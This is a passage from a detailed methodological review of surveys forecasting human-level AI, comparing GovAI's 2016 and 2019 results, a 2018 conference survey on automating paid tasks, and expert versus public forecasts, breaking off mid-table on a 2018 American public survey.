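GovAI's 2019 survey repeated much of the 2016 round of the main series, so the two can be compared. The year by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving hardly changed between the two separate samples, going from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, it went from 2062 to 2076. Many forecasts for narrower achievements, such as an AI-written bestseller, moved earlier.

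### The people GovAI asked twice

When two surveys question different people, a change in the result can mean that researchers changed their minds or just that different researchers answered. An unchanged result is also ambiguous. Among respondents whose background is known, the share with a first degree from Asia rose from about 33% in 2016 to 39% in 2019. These researchers gave earlier dates in both surveys, so their larger share would have pulled the 2019 forecast earlier and could have hidden a shift toward later dates among individuals. Questioning the same people again avoids this problem and can also show whether individual forecasts moved in opposite directions while the average stayed stable.

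GovAI wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, but only 84 replied, and it could match only 49 of them to usable forecasts from both years. Only 14% of those who replied had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. That may be why the panel's 2016 forecast, 2062, was already later than the full 2016 sample's.

GovAI asked the panel about the original 2016 milestone, high-level machine intelligence, and gave each person the same question format as before. A change in wording therefore can't explain the shift in the panel's forecasts.

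| Chance that the milestone has arrived | Panel, 2016 | Panel, 2019 | Separate sample, 2016 | Separate sample, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2037 | 2042 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2062 | 2076 | 2058 | 2060 |
| 90% | 2105 | 2134 | 2106 | 2107 |

Between 2016 and 2019, the panel's expected wait for AGI grew from 46 years to 57. If its members had kept to their original dates, the wait would have shrunk by three years.

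Still, the shift was not statistically significant. GovAI tested it with randomization inference, which means randomly shuffling the labels "2016" and "2019" many times and counting how often the two curves end up at least as far apart as they were in the real data. This happened in about 10% of shuffles when distance was measured by the area between the curves, and in about 11% when it was measured by the widest vertical gap, which was 19 percentage points in the real data. Both results are above the usual 5% threshold.

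Because the panel has only 49 people and they disagree this much, a few revised answers can change the result a lot. Among the 27 who were asked the fixed-probabilities question, the mean time until a 50% chance fell from 453 years to 125, while the median fell only from 47 to 40. The panel is too small to show whether researchers had become more pessimistic.

The delay comes entirely from the 22 people who got the fixed-years question. Their median probability of arrival within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The forecast from the 27 people who got the fixed-probabilities question moved slightly earlier, from 2063 (47 years after 2016) to 2059 (40 years after 2019). GovAI tested the two groups separately and found a p-value of 0.026 for fixed years and 0.86 for fixed probabilities. The fixed-years result is slightly above the 0.025 threshold that a Holm correction for two tests would require.

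The 2076 date also depends heavily on the gamma curve, because at least half of the fixed-years group put the chance at 10% or less for the last year they were asked about.

### Two separate samples

Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AGI in 42 years, and a separate group surveyed in 2019 expected it in 41. In GovAI's test, random shuffling produced a gap at least this large about 60% of the time, so there is no sign of a real change.

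However, the two samples answered different questions. The 2019 survey used an easier milestone, which should have made the forecast earlier, but it also dropped the assumption that science continues undisturbed, which should have made the forecast later. Nobody knows how large either effect was. If the easier milestone had the larger effect, researchers had become a little more cautious in forecasting human-level AI. There is also a hint of this in the panel results.

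The 2058 figure comes from GovAI's reanalysis of the 2016 answers with its median parameters method. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* averaged the individual curves and got 2061. In an average, respondents who think the milestone is very remote lower the group's probability for decades, but how remote they think it is has much less effect on median parameters. Comparing the published 2061 with GovAI's 2060 suggests that the forecast came a year closer. The consistent comparison, 2058 with 2060, shows a two-year delay, but both differences are too small to mean anything.

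### Forecasts for narrower milestones

GovAI also asked each respondent about three narrower milestones, chosen from 18 from the 2016 survey and a handful of new ones. Each milestone received about 36 forecasts, roughly 18 in each question format. By GovAI's main method, respondents in 2019 expected 13 of the 18 shared milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016. The forecasts were 24.7 years earlier for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller, 11.9 years earlier for AI routinely proving publishable theorems, and 29.3 years earlier for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates.

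The shift looks more impressive because the 2019 survey used a stricter definition of reaching a milestone. In 2016 a milestone only had to be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could reach it within a year if it chose to. In 2019 someone had to have reached it publicly. A milestone can't be reached before it is feasible, so *Forecasting AI Progress* argues that an earlier date in 2019 must reflect a real change in belief, while a later one may reflect only the change in wording.

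This argument works only if the task stayed the same or became harder. GovAI made some tasks harder in 2019. The history essay went from high-school to college level, and the book had to reach the bestseller list, whereas in 2016 it only had to be good enough to do so. But GovAI made the task of assembling any LEGO set easier by allowing specialized robotics hardware, which the 2016 version ruled out. *Forecasting AI Progress* nevertheless cites LEGO as an example of growing optimism.

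The next table gives the shift in the 50% year under two methods, followed by the median answers in each question format. The surveys were a little over three years apart, so an expected date moved earlier only if the predicted wait shrank by more than that.

| Milestone | Shift, median parameters | Shift, mean probabilities | Years until a 50% chance, 2016 and 2019 | Chance within 10 years, 2016 and 2019 |
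|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 29.3 years sooner | 18.5 sooner | 35, then 12.5 | 5%, then 50% |
| Write a bestseller | 24.7 sooner | 14.7 sooner | 30, then 15 | 1%, then 20% |
| Prove publishable theorems | 11.9 sooner | 18.0 sooner | 50, then 20 | 5%, then 12% |
| Beat professional testers at Atari games | 9.4 sooner | 2.3 sooner | 10, then 4 | 50%, then 90% |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 6.9 sooner | 2.0 later | 10, then 9 | 58%, then 60% |
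| Write simple Python code | 3.1 sooner | 2.9 later | 10, then 10 | 50%, then 70% |
| Write a history essay | 1.6 later | 0.3 later | 7, then 10 | 25%, then 85% |
| Fold laundry | 2.1 later | 3.7 later | 5.5, then 10 | 55%, then 80% |
| Handle phone banking | 3.5 later | 1.5 later | 6, then 8 | 40%, then 90% |

Only 7 of the 18 milestones moved closer under mean probabilities, the method GovAI had originally planned to use. The Atari milestone shows why the methods give such different results. In 2016, the median answer was 10 years among people who had to name a year, and 50% among people who had to give the chance within 10 years, so both answers point to 2026. The median parameters curve puts the 50% point in late 2033 because its shape and scale can come from different people. The 2019 forecast of 2024 is therefore about nine years earlier than the curve's date, but only about two years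 earlier than the date people gave in 2016.

GovAI also changed the periods in the fixed-years question for milestones from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10, so ten years went from being the shortest period to the longest. The median chance within 10 years rose for all 18 milestones. For the history essay it rose from 25% to 85%, even though respondents who were asked to name a year expected a longer wait than in 2016. The answers for phone banking conflict in the same way. Perhaps people tend to give a low number for the shortest period they see and a high number for the longest, whatever those periods are.

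The shifts for the Putnam, the bestseller and the theorems are more robust. The forecast for each milestone moved at least 11 years closer under both methods, and also among people who were asked to name a year, whose question format hadn't changed. But the samples were small. GovAI used the area between the curves to calculate p-values of 0.012 for the Putnam, 0.055 for the bestseller and 0.27 for the theorems, none of which would be significant after a Holm correction for 18 milestones.

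### Why the long-term forecast stayed put

*Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that the earlier date for a bestseller may reflect progress in language processing. Google had published BERT, an influential language model, in 2018. This explanation fits the bestseller well but not translation, for which respondents gave a date about a year later than in the 2016 survey. Progress in language processing is also not an obvious reason to expect a machine to win a mathematics contest decades sooner.

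The change of periods better explains the smaller shifts. GovAI's question about human-level AI still used periods as long as 50 years, so the new, shorter periods could have raised the milestone forecasts without affecting the forecast for human-level AI. The shorter periods can't explain the three large shifts, which also appear among people who never saw any periods.

For those three, the definition of human-level AI probably matters more. Machines must do nearly all economically relevant tasks to reach it, so the last tasks to be automated determine the date. A researcher could decide that theorem proving will come 20 years sooner without changing the long-term forecast, because robots still can't fold laundry. In 2016 respondents expected publishable theorems in 2056, about when they expected machines to do everything. By 2019 the forecast for theorems had moved to 2044, 16 years before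 human-level AI. GovAI didn't ask which tasks respondents thought would come last, so this explanation is a guess, though respondents did move the date for laundry later.

Respondents may also have treated the two kinds of question separately, in which case news that changed one forecast might not have changed the other. If they had answered both from a general view of how fast AI was progressing, those who expected human-level AI early should have expected the milestones early too. GovAI found no significant correlation between the two in 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people. A respondent who expected to wait twice as long for human-level AI expected to wait only about 5% longer for a given milestone, with a 95% range from roughly 16% shorter to 31% longer.

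Panel members showed no sign of becoming more optimistic about the milestones. The 41 who forecast milestones in both years showed no significant overall change, and those who named years gave longer timelines in 2019 (p = 0.04). Very few people forecast any single milestone. The one panel member who named a year for the Putnam shortened their forecast from 200 years to five, while the only one asked about the bestseller lengthened theirs from 50 years to 70. The three large shifts between the separate samples could therefore be partly due to different people answering.

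### How the milestones turned out

GovAI counted two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by the start of 2022. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at six-player Texas hold'em poker. In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard test set. The 2019 respondents, surveyed only about six months before that announcement, had forecast the Atari milestone for 2024.

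How early these achievements were depends again on the method. GovAI calculated that poker arrived two years ahead of the 2016 forecast and Atari more than 13 years ahead. In *atari early*, Katja Grace used the raw medians, which put poker in 2019, the year it happened, and Atari in 2026. She also pointed out that the World Series of Poker, which the milestone named, includes other variants of the game, and that there are hundreds of Atari games. She still thought the Atari milestone had more likely than not become feasible, partly because researchers had picked most of the 57 games at random.

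Other milestones were late. Both groups of respondents expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds before it reached any other milestone GovAI asked about in 2019, but AI still hadn't done so when GovAI published its results in June 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by January 2022, and two were. The 2019 forecasts implied between one and two, and one was. Chance could easily explain both differences.

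Levermore (2023) assessed all 32 of the 2016 milestones in February 2023 and judged that 10 had been met, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone was met, 0 if not), so lower is better, and answering 50% every time would give 0.25. Moving every forecast later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse.

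Levermore concludes that the experts did fairly well, which seems a little generous. Ten of the 32 milestones were met, so someone who gave each a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21, although they would have had to guess the total correctly in advance. On the other hand, Levermore rounded many forecasts down to the nearest stated probability, which probably made the experts' score worse. His judgments of which milestones were met are also debatable. He marked Atari as not met, while GovAI and Grace thought it had been. He judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

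AI has since advanced in mathematics much faster than either group expected. The 2016 respondents expected it to reach the Putnam milestone around 2060, and the 2019 respondents around 2031. At the December 2025 competition, an official proctor gave the start-up Axiom the problems as each part of the exam began. Axiom's system solved all 12, eight of them within the exam time, according to the company's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The best human score was 110 out of 120, according to *LEAP* (2026). Eight problems are worth at most 80 points, so the system would have lost to the best human under exam conditions, but the milestone has no time limit. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that another system, the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, also solved all 12.

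The theorem milestone requires AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems itself. By May 2026, peer-reviewed journals had accepted proofs from Axiom's system, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In October, OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to problems across mathematics. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* compares this to the upheaval software engineers had already been through. By early December, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the company's model Claude, according to the *Math* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. AI now proves publishable theorems routinely, about 18 years before the 2019 respondents' date of 2044. It is still unclear whether AI can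 also come up with the theorems itself, since people had already posed the Riemann hypothesis and the problems OpenAI's model solved.

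## The 2018 survey of attendees at three AI conferences

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people do for pay. The median respondent expected an even chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. GovAI's survey a year later didn't ask separately about the last and hardest tasks for AI, and the 2018 survey came closer to doing so.

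### Who answered

Two of the conferences, ICML and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), took place back to back in Stockholm in July 2018. The third, the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI), took place in Prague that August. HLAI was much more specialized, though one track was for a wider audience. It joined the annual conference on AGI with two smaller meetings, one on AI modeled on the brain and one on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Rosa (2018), whose company GoodAI organized HLAI, reports in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* that over 500 people came.

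Gruetzemacher and colleagues picked attendees at random, asked them to take part, and emailed those who agreed a link to the questionnaire. Anyone who hadn't finished it got two reminders.

| | Addresses collected | Complete responses | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML and IJCAI | 286 | 119 | 42% |
| HLAI | 120 | 45 | 38% |
| Total | 406 | 164 | 40% |

The rates for the separate conferences follow from the counts. The paper gives 37.5% for the Stockholm conferences and 50.6% for HLAI, which can't be right. The 37.5% figure is exactly the rate for HLAI, so somebody probably mixed up the rows, and the 50.6% figure doesn't match any rate calculated from the counts.

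The 40% completion rate isn't comparable to the 11% of GovAI's invitees who gave usable forecasts, because everyone among the 406 had already agreed to take part. The paper doesn't report how many people refused when approached, and a researcher who thinks such forecasts are worthless would probably have refused then. Another 39 people started the questionnaire but didn't finish it.

HLAI attendees supplied 27% of the complete responses. Researchers who work on AGI were surely a much smaller share of the field in 2018, so the combined results give their views extra weight. This matters because they expected everything much sooner than the other respondents did.

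### Shares of paid tasks

The researchers wanted forecasts of transformative AI, but they left that term out of the questionnaire, along with "AGI" and all similar terms. They thought the concept was too ambiguous to forecast directly, and people working on AI strategy had not agreed on how much of society AI would have to transform to qualify. They also suspected that people who build specialized systems could judge more modest, concrete milestones without having to imagine self-improving AI or a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

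The questionnaire instead asked about "human tasks", defined as all the unique tasks that people currently do for pay. A job consists of many tasks, so AI might, for example, do half of what a lawyer does without replacing any lawyer entirely. To count as able to do a task, AI had to perform it at least as well as a typical human. The question set no condition on price and covered what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

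Driving a truck occupies millions of people and restoring old clocks very few, but each could count as one unique task. AI could therefore do 50% of all unique tasks while doing much more or much less than 50% of the world's paid work. Respondents had no list of tasks, so each had to estimate the total number as well as the share AI could do.

The survey also distinguished between narrow and broadly capable AI. A narrow system does one task or one class of tasks. In the narrow scenarios, respondents estimated when AI systems would *collectively* be able to do a given share of tasks. One program might read X-rays, another might draft contracts, and thousands more might cover the rest. The researchers compare this to the "comprehensive AI services" of Eric Drexler, who argued that many specialized services could together do the work people usually imagine a single general AI doing. In the broadly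 capable scenarios, a single algorithm has to do the whole share, which is much closer to AGI. The researchers didn't include a broadly capable scenario for 50% of tasks because they doubted that an algorithm that general would be limited to half.

A broadly capable system that can do 90% of tasks also meets the narrow milestone, which requires only that AI systems collectively can do 90% of tasks. The broad milestone therefore cannot come before the narrow one, and this provides a simple check that the answers are consistent.

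### The forecasts

Attendees first estimated what share of tasks AI could do in 2018, 2023 and 2028. The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. Individual answers for each date ranged over almost the whole scale, and the researchers concede that the answers therefore have "minimal value for quantitative forecasting". They think the direction of change is more informative. Most answers were toward the low end of the scale for 2018 and 2023 and toward the high end for 2028.

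The other five questions asked when each scenario would be feasible. They used the fixed-probabilities format, which tends to produce earlier dates. The table shows the median answers, the calendar year for the 50% answer, and the number of people whose answers implied "never".

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | 50% year | Implied "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems do 50% of tasks | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years | 2028 | 5 |
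| Narrow systems do 90% | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 2043 | 6 |
| One broadly capable system does 90% | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years | 2050 or 2051 | 8 |
| Narrow systems do 99% | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years | 2068 | 15 |
| One broadly capable system does 99% | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years | 2068 | 15 |

The answers to the two kinds of question agree fairly well. If AI could do 40% of tasks in 2023 and 60% in 2028, it would reach 50% around the start of 2026. Respondents asked to name a date for 50% of tasks said 2028.

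The share of tasks AI must be able to do affects the forecast more than whether a single system must do them all. Requiring a single system adds 7.5 years at 90% of tasks and nothing at 99%, while going from 90% to 99% adds between 17.5 and 25 years. Many respondents may have reasoned that AI able to do 99% of tasks would have to be general anyway. Some may have preferred round numbers, such as 50 or 100 years, for something remote. A combined forecast based on curves fitted to each person's answers shows a small difference at 99%, reaching 50% probability in about 50 years for narrow systems and 56 for a single system.

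These results also show how much the wording of a milestone can affect forecasts. The same respondents gave five scenarios a 50% chance of happening by dates ranging from 2028 to 2068, though all five would count as transformative AI. The 90% scenario for narrow systems resembles GovAI's milestone, but its date is much earlier than GovAI's 2060. A later section discusses this gap.

On average, respondents put a 50% chance of AI being able to do 90% of tasks 65 years away for narrow systems and 61 years away for a broadly capable one. These means are inconsistent, because the broad milestone can't come first. A few very large answers probably distorted them, and the researchers excluded slightly different people from each scenario. The medians are in the right order throughout.

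### Respondents who expected "never"

Gruetzemacher and colleagues let respondents enter any number and gave them no "never" option. They counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never", and some respondents confirmed in the comment boxes that they had entered a huge number to mean "never". Müller and Bostrom's survey had offered a "never" option and capped answers at 5,000 years.

Fifteen of the 164 people, or 9%, gave at least one answer like this. All fifteen did so for both 99% scenarios, but only five did so for the scenario in which AI does half of all tasks. Most of these skeptics therefore accepted that AI could take over a great deal of human work but doubted that it could do nearly all of it.

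The true share of skeptics could be higher or lower than 9%. The 5,000-year rule may miss some skeptics who entered lower numbers. It also counts someone who answered 50 years for a 50% chance and 10,000 years for a 90% chance, even though that person thinks "never" is possible but doesn't expect it.

The researchers left these answers out of their numerical analysis, so the medians describe only the people who expected the milestone to arrive eventually. This probably has little effect on the medians. If the fifteen had been counted as infinitely long waits, the median for the 99% scenarios would have moved from the 50th to roughly the 55th percentile of the remaining answers. Excluding them matters more for the far end of the forecast. If 9% or 10% of a group says "never", the group's average probability can't rise much above 90%, however long the wait.

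### The difference between Stockholm and Prague

Forecasts differed most clearly between conferences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a regression to estimate how forecasts varied with conference, occupation, region of residence and gender. They first removed seven people in jobs such as sales and journalism, which left 157. For each scenario, they modeled the logarithm of the 50% answer and the logarithm of the number of years between the 10% and 90% answers.

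For a single system that does 99% of tasks, the coefficient for HLAI attendance was −0.774. Converted like GovAI's coefficients, it means HLAI attendees predicted a wait about 54% shorter than similar people in Stockholm did (e^(−0.774) ≈ 0.46).

| Scenario | Coefficient for the 50% answer | HLAI attendees' wait | p-value | HLAI attendees' range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 50% of tasks | −0.378 | 31% shorter | 0.061 | 41% narrower |
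| Narrow, 90% | −0.676 | 49% shorter | 0.002 | 57% narrower |
| Broad, 90% | −0.687 | 50% shorter | below 0.001 | 51% narrower |
| Narrow, 99% | −0.624 | 46% shorter | 0.002 | 46% narrower |
| Broad, 99% | −0.774 | 54% shorter | below 0.001 | 53% narrower |

This is stronger evidence than any of GovAI's regression results. With ten factors in the model, a Holm correction requires the strongest result to have a p-value of 0.005 or less, and the conference effect meets that threshold in four of the five scenarios. The two groups differed less on the easiest milestone, machines doing half of all paid tasks. Someone can expect that soon and still doubt that machines will ever think like people.

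The paper also concludes that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, but most of that follows from their shorter waits. Suppose someone in Stockholm gives 30, 60 and 120 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points of the hardest scenario. A second person whose answers are 0.46 times as long gives about 14, 28 and 55 years. The range shrinks from 90 years to about 41, but the second person is no more certain than the first, since both expect to wait twice as long for 90% as for 50%. For three of the five scenarios, the range shrinks almost exactly in proportion to the wait. For the other two, it is about 15% narrower than the shorter wait alone would make it, which is only slight evidence that HLAI attendees were more confident.

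*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the journal version of the survey, reports a median forecast among HLAI attendees of a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of human tasks within 15 years, or by 2033. The median for the whole sample was 25 years.

The regression can't show why the groups differ. People who expect AGI soon have a reason to work on it and to travel to a conference about it, so the gap may have existed before the Prague conference. People who work on AGI also know more about that kind of research, but they have more to gain from believing in it. Although the conference effect is large, researchers at the same conference disagreed widely, and all the factors together account for only 6% to 16% of the variation in the 50% answers.

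Asian-educated researchers gave early dates in the main series and GovAI's survey, but in this survey people living in Asia gave longer waits than people living in North America for all five scenarios, by between about 50% and 85% based on their coefficients. The paper doesn't test this difference, which may be due to chance. The difference also doesn't necessarily contradict GovAI's result, because most of GovAI's Asian-educated respondents didn't work in Asia. The sample included only seven women, too few to show anything about gender.

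### A second poll in Prague

GoodAI and SingularityNET, two companies that work on AGI, ran their own poll of HLAI attendees. Nearly 40% of respondents expected AGI in five to ten years, another 28% expected it within two decades, and 2% thought it would never come, according to Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018). The article doesn't include the number of respondents or account for the remaining 30% or so.

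GoodAI's chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva, told Velinger in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (2018) that the poll was an online survey running during the conference. When she spoke, about halfway through, more than 40% of respondents had chosen five to ten years. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) calls the poll a "practice survey" for a worldwide public opinion survey that the company was planning.

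The poll is weak evidence of what AI experts believe, although news coverage presented it as evidence of their views. Its organizers were trying to build AGI, its respondents chose to take part, and some may have come for the talks aimed at a wider audience. Ben Goertzel, the head of SingularityNET, took the results as a sign that "an increasing number of experts" expected AGI sooner than most people thought, but a single poll can't show an increase.

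Yet its results are close to those of the more careful survey. If nearly 40% expected AGI within ten years and about 68% within twenty, the middle respondent expected it in about 14 years. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, HLAI attendees gave 15 years for AI that can do 90% of tasks. The questions differed and some people may have answered both, but the typical HLAI attendee probably expected something like AGI in the early 2030s.

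Earlier surveys at similar conferences had also produced early dates. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes a poll of 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference. Their median date for a 50% chance that AI would pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, was 2040. At the 2011 conference, nearly half of 60 participants expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* (2018). People from AGI conferences also made up over 40% of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents and gave the earliest dates. A survey's result can therefore depend considerably on how many AGI conference attendees it includes.

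### A test of forecasting skill

Most surveys of AI researchers include no way to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to do this by including four questions about events that might happen within about three years. Two were about whether level-four self-driving cars, which need no human driver under certain conditions, would be available by the end of 2019, and whether level-five cars, which need none anywhere, would be available by the end of 2021. The third was about the quality of future milestones from DeepMind. The fourth depended on the conference. In Stockholm it was whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and in Prague it was whether anyone would use deepfakes to influence the coming American elections.

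The researchers published before the outcomes of all these questions were known, so they used a substitute they called "naïve calibration". They assumed that nobody without inside information should give a future event a 0% or 100% chance, and they flagged the 41 of 157 experts (about a quarter) who had done so at least once. They then added this flag to the regression.

People who claimed certainty did not give clearly earlier or later 50% dates than the others in any scenario. Claiming certainty did predict the width of the range for the two 99% scenarios, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.01. For the hardest scenario, adding this factor to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 7.5% to 9.4% for the date and from 5.6% to 11.4% for the range. But in the other four scenarios, the model explained slightly less of the variation in dates than before. An extra factor can't cause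 that if the respondents and the measure stay the same, so something else in the calculation must have changed. The researchers call the results inconclusive and recommend a better-designed experiment.

A more basic weakness of the method is that it tests how people express a forecast without checking whether the forecast was right. A respondent who gave a 0% chance to an event that never happened made a perfect forecast but still failed the test. Waiting for the outcomes wouldn't have helped much. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and four events are far too few to show that.

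People who claim to be certain about the future do not explain most of the difference between conferences. HLAI attendees' predicted waits for the hardest scenario were 54% shorter before the researchers adjusted for test scores and 52% shorter afterward.

### Forecasts about computing power

The last two questions were about computing power. Respondents saw a chart from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of how much computing power developers had used to train well-known AI systems. The amount had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. Respondents gave the probability that this trend would continue for another five years and for another ten. In their combined forecast, the chance that it would last ten years was more than 75%.

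It is hard to see how the trend could have lasted ten years, because doubling every 3.5 months for that long multiplies compute by about 21 billion. OpenAI estimated that the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars. Even if that hardware cost only $1 million and chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports since 2023, the hardware for the largest run of 2028 would cost about $400 trillion. Training for ten times as long would reduce that to $40 trillion, but OpenAI put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year.

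OpenAI was more careful than the respondents. It argued that people shouldn't be confident the trend would stop "in the short term", but expected cost and the physical limits of chips to slow growth eventually.

The trend had already broken by about the time of the survey. Between 2018 and 2021, compute for the largest training run doubled less than once, when the trend would have meant about ten doublings, according to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* also finds a slowdown around 2018, after which compute for the leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, compared with more than tenfold on OpenAI's chart. The 4.2-fold figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used far more compute than anything else at the time. Including them lowers it to 3.3-fold. They also made growth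 look steeper on OpenAI's chart, because they came near the end of the period it covers.

Compute for language models has grown somewhat faster. According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Even if compute had grown fivefold every year since the survey, it would have increased about 390,000-fold over the eight years, compared with about 180 million-fold under the trend that respondents saw.

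Taken literally, the forecast failed well before its ten years were up. Many respondents probably meant only that compute would keep growing exponentially and very fast, and so far they have been right about that. Either way, this is a reason to be cautious about the survey's other answers, because the people who endorsed this trend were experts looking at a chart of it, and few of them seem to have worked out what it implied.

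The other question asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute. Just over half, 51.2%, thought the rate of progress would at least double. The researchers describe this as a consensus that compute helps, but nearly half of the respondents expected a smaller gain, which suggests that they saw a shortage of ideas as the main obstacle. Similarly, attendees of the 2009 AGI conference moved their forecasts by only a few years when the organizers asked them to imagine $100 billion in funding. Epoch AI has since estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 came from larger scale, so many of the 2018 respondents probably underestimated how much compute would matter.

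### The journal version

The 2020 article reports the same survey but calls the respondents "practitioners" where the first version calls them experts, rounds the 21.5% up to 22%, and presents the forecasts as predictions of labor displacement. It urges researchers who study the future of work to take seriously the possibility that AI will displace most human labor, even without reaching human level.

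That advice is reasonable, but respondents forecast when AI would be *able* to do certain tasks, not when it would displace workers. Employers may keep people on for years after that because AI costs more, the law requires a human, or customers prefer one. The article says that HLAI attendees expect 90% labor displacement in 15 years, but they weren't asked about displacement. The 2019 version was more cautious, stating that the study by design leads to no conclusions about the economic impact.

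The two versions also differ on one result. The article's abstract gives a median wait of 15 years for a 10% chance that AI can do 99% of tasks. The 2019 version gives 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a single system. Its 15-year figure is for a different scenario, in which one broadly capable system does 90% of tasks, so the number in the abstract may have come from the wrong column. The difference matters to anyone using the survey to assess early risks, because respondents' one-in-ten chance of nearly complete automation comes by 2033 in the abstract but in 2043 or later in the 2019 version.

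## Experts and the public asked when human-level AI will arrive

Surveys in 2017 and 2018 found that people outside AI expected human-level machines decades sooner than researchers did. By 2025 and 2026 the public mostly expected slower progress than experts. The surveys used different questions and sampled different kinds of people, so it is hard to tell how much of this reversal is a real change of opinion.

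### Researchers and readers in 2017

For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked three groups the same questions in January and February 2017. The 200 AI experts had published at one of two leading conferences, in 2011 or 2015. The 101 robotics experts had published at a leading robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society, and Walsh kept sending questionnaires until at least 100 of them had replied. The 548 non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for a general audience. All three groups estimated when machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person, a milestone taken from Müller and Bostrom.

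| Chance that the milestone has arrived | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

These years are less exact than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Walsh calculated the 2061 figure by drawing a line between the share of AI experts who had chosen 2050 or earlier and the share who had chosen 2075 or earlier, then finding where the line crossed one half. The median expert in both fields picked 2075 for the 50% point, and the median reader picked 2040.

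The experts' 90% years, 2109 and 2118, are even less reliable. A median later than 2100 means that more than half of the experts chose "after 2100" or "never", and neither option has a date, so the responses support only an answer of "after 2100, if at all". Walsh must have assigned a date to "after 2100" to get specific years, but doesn't give it.

Walsh's main interest was jobs. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47% of employment in the United States was at risk of automation within two decades. Their estimate came from a machine learning model trained on 70 occupations that a small group of economists and machine learning researchers had labeled by hand, with 37 judged to be at risk. Walsh asked his three groups to classify the same 70 occupations. On average, robotics experts put 29.0 of them at risk, AI experts 31.1 and readers 36.5. The difference between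 the two kinds of expert could easily be due to chance, but the difference between experts and readers is unlikely to be.

Respondents who gave a later date for human-level machines also tended to say fewer jobs were at risk. Walsh argues that the experts were cautious about jobs because they thought the technology had further to go, and that society may therefore have more time to prepare than the public fears. But this link doesn't show that one belief led to the other. Someone who is generally impressed by AI may, for that reason, both give an early date and consider many jobs at risk.

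The groups also disagreed much less about jobs than about when human-level AI will arrive. Readers expected it in 22 years and AI experts in 44, but readers rated only 17% more occupations as at risk. That difference is about half a standard deviation, so many readers rated fewer occupations as at risk than the average expert did.

The survey's biggest weakness is its lay group, which was recruited through an article about Libratus, a poker program that had just beaten some of the world's top players. These respondents had chosen to read about a victory for AI, had just done so, and were interested enough to click on a survey. The article also described Frey and Osborne's work on automation, which may have influenced their answers about jobs as well. The median reader put 37 occupations at risk, the same number as Frey and Osborne's group.

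These readers also differed from the public in other ways. About 85% had a university degree, 40% earned $100,000 or more, and only 11% were 65 or older. The survey shows that they expected more than the experts did, but not that "the public" expects too much too soon, as Walsh concludes.

### The American public's forecast for 2026

A representative sample of Americans gave an even earlier date. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 adults in 2018 and reported their forecasts in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a study of American attitudes to AI. The table shows the median probability respondents gave that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years.

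| | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
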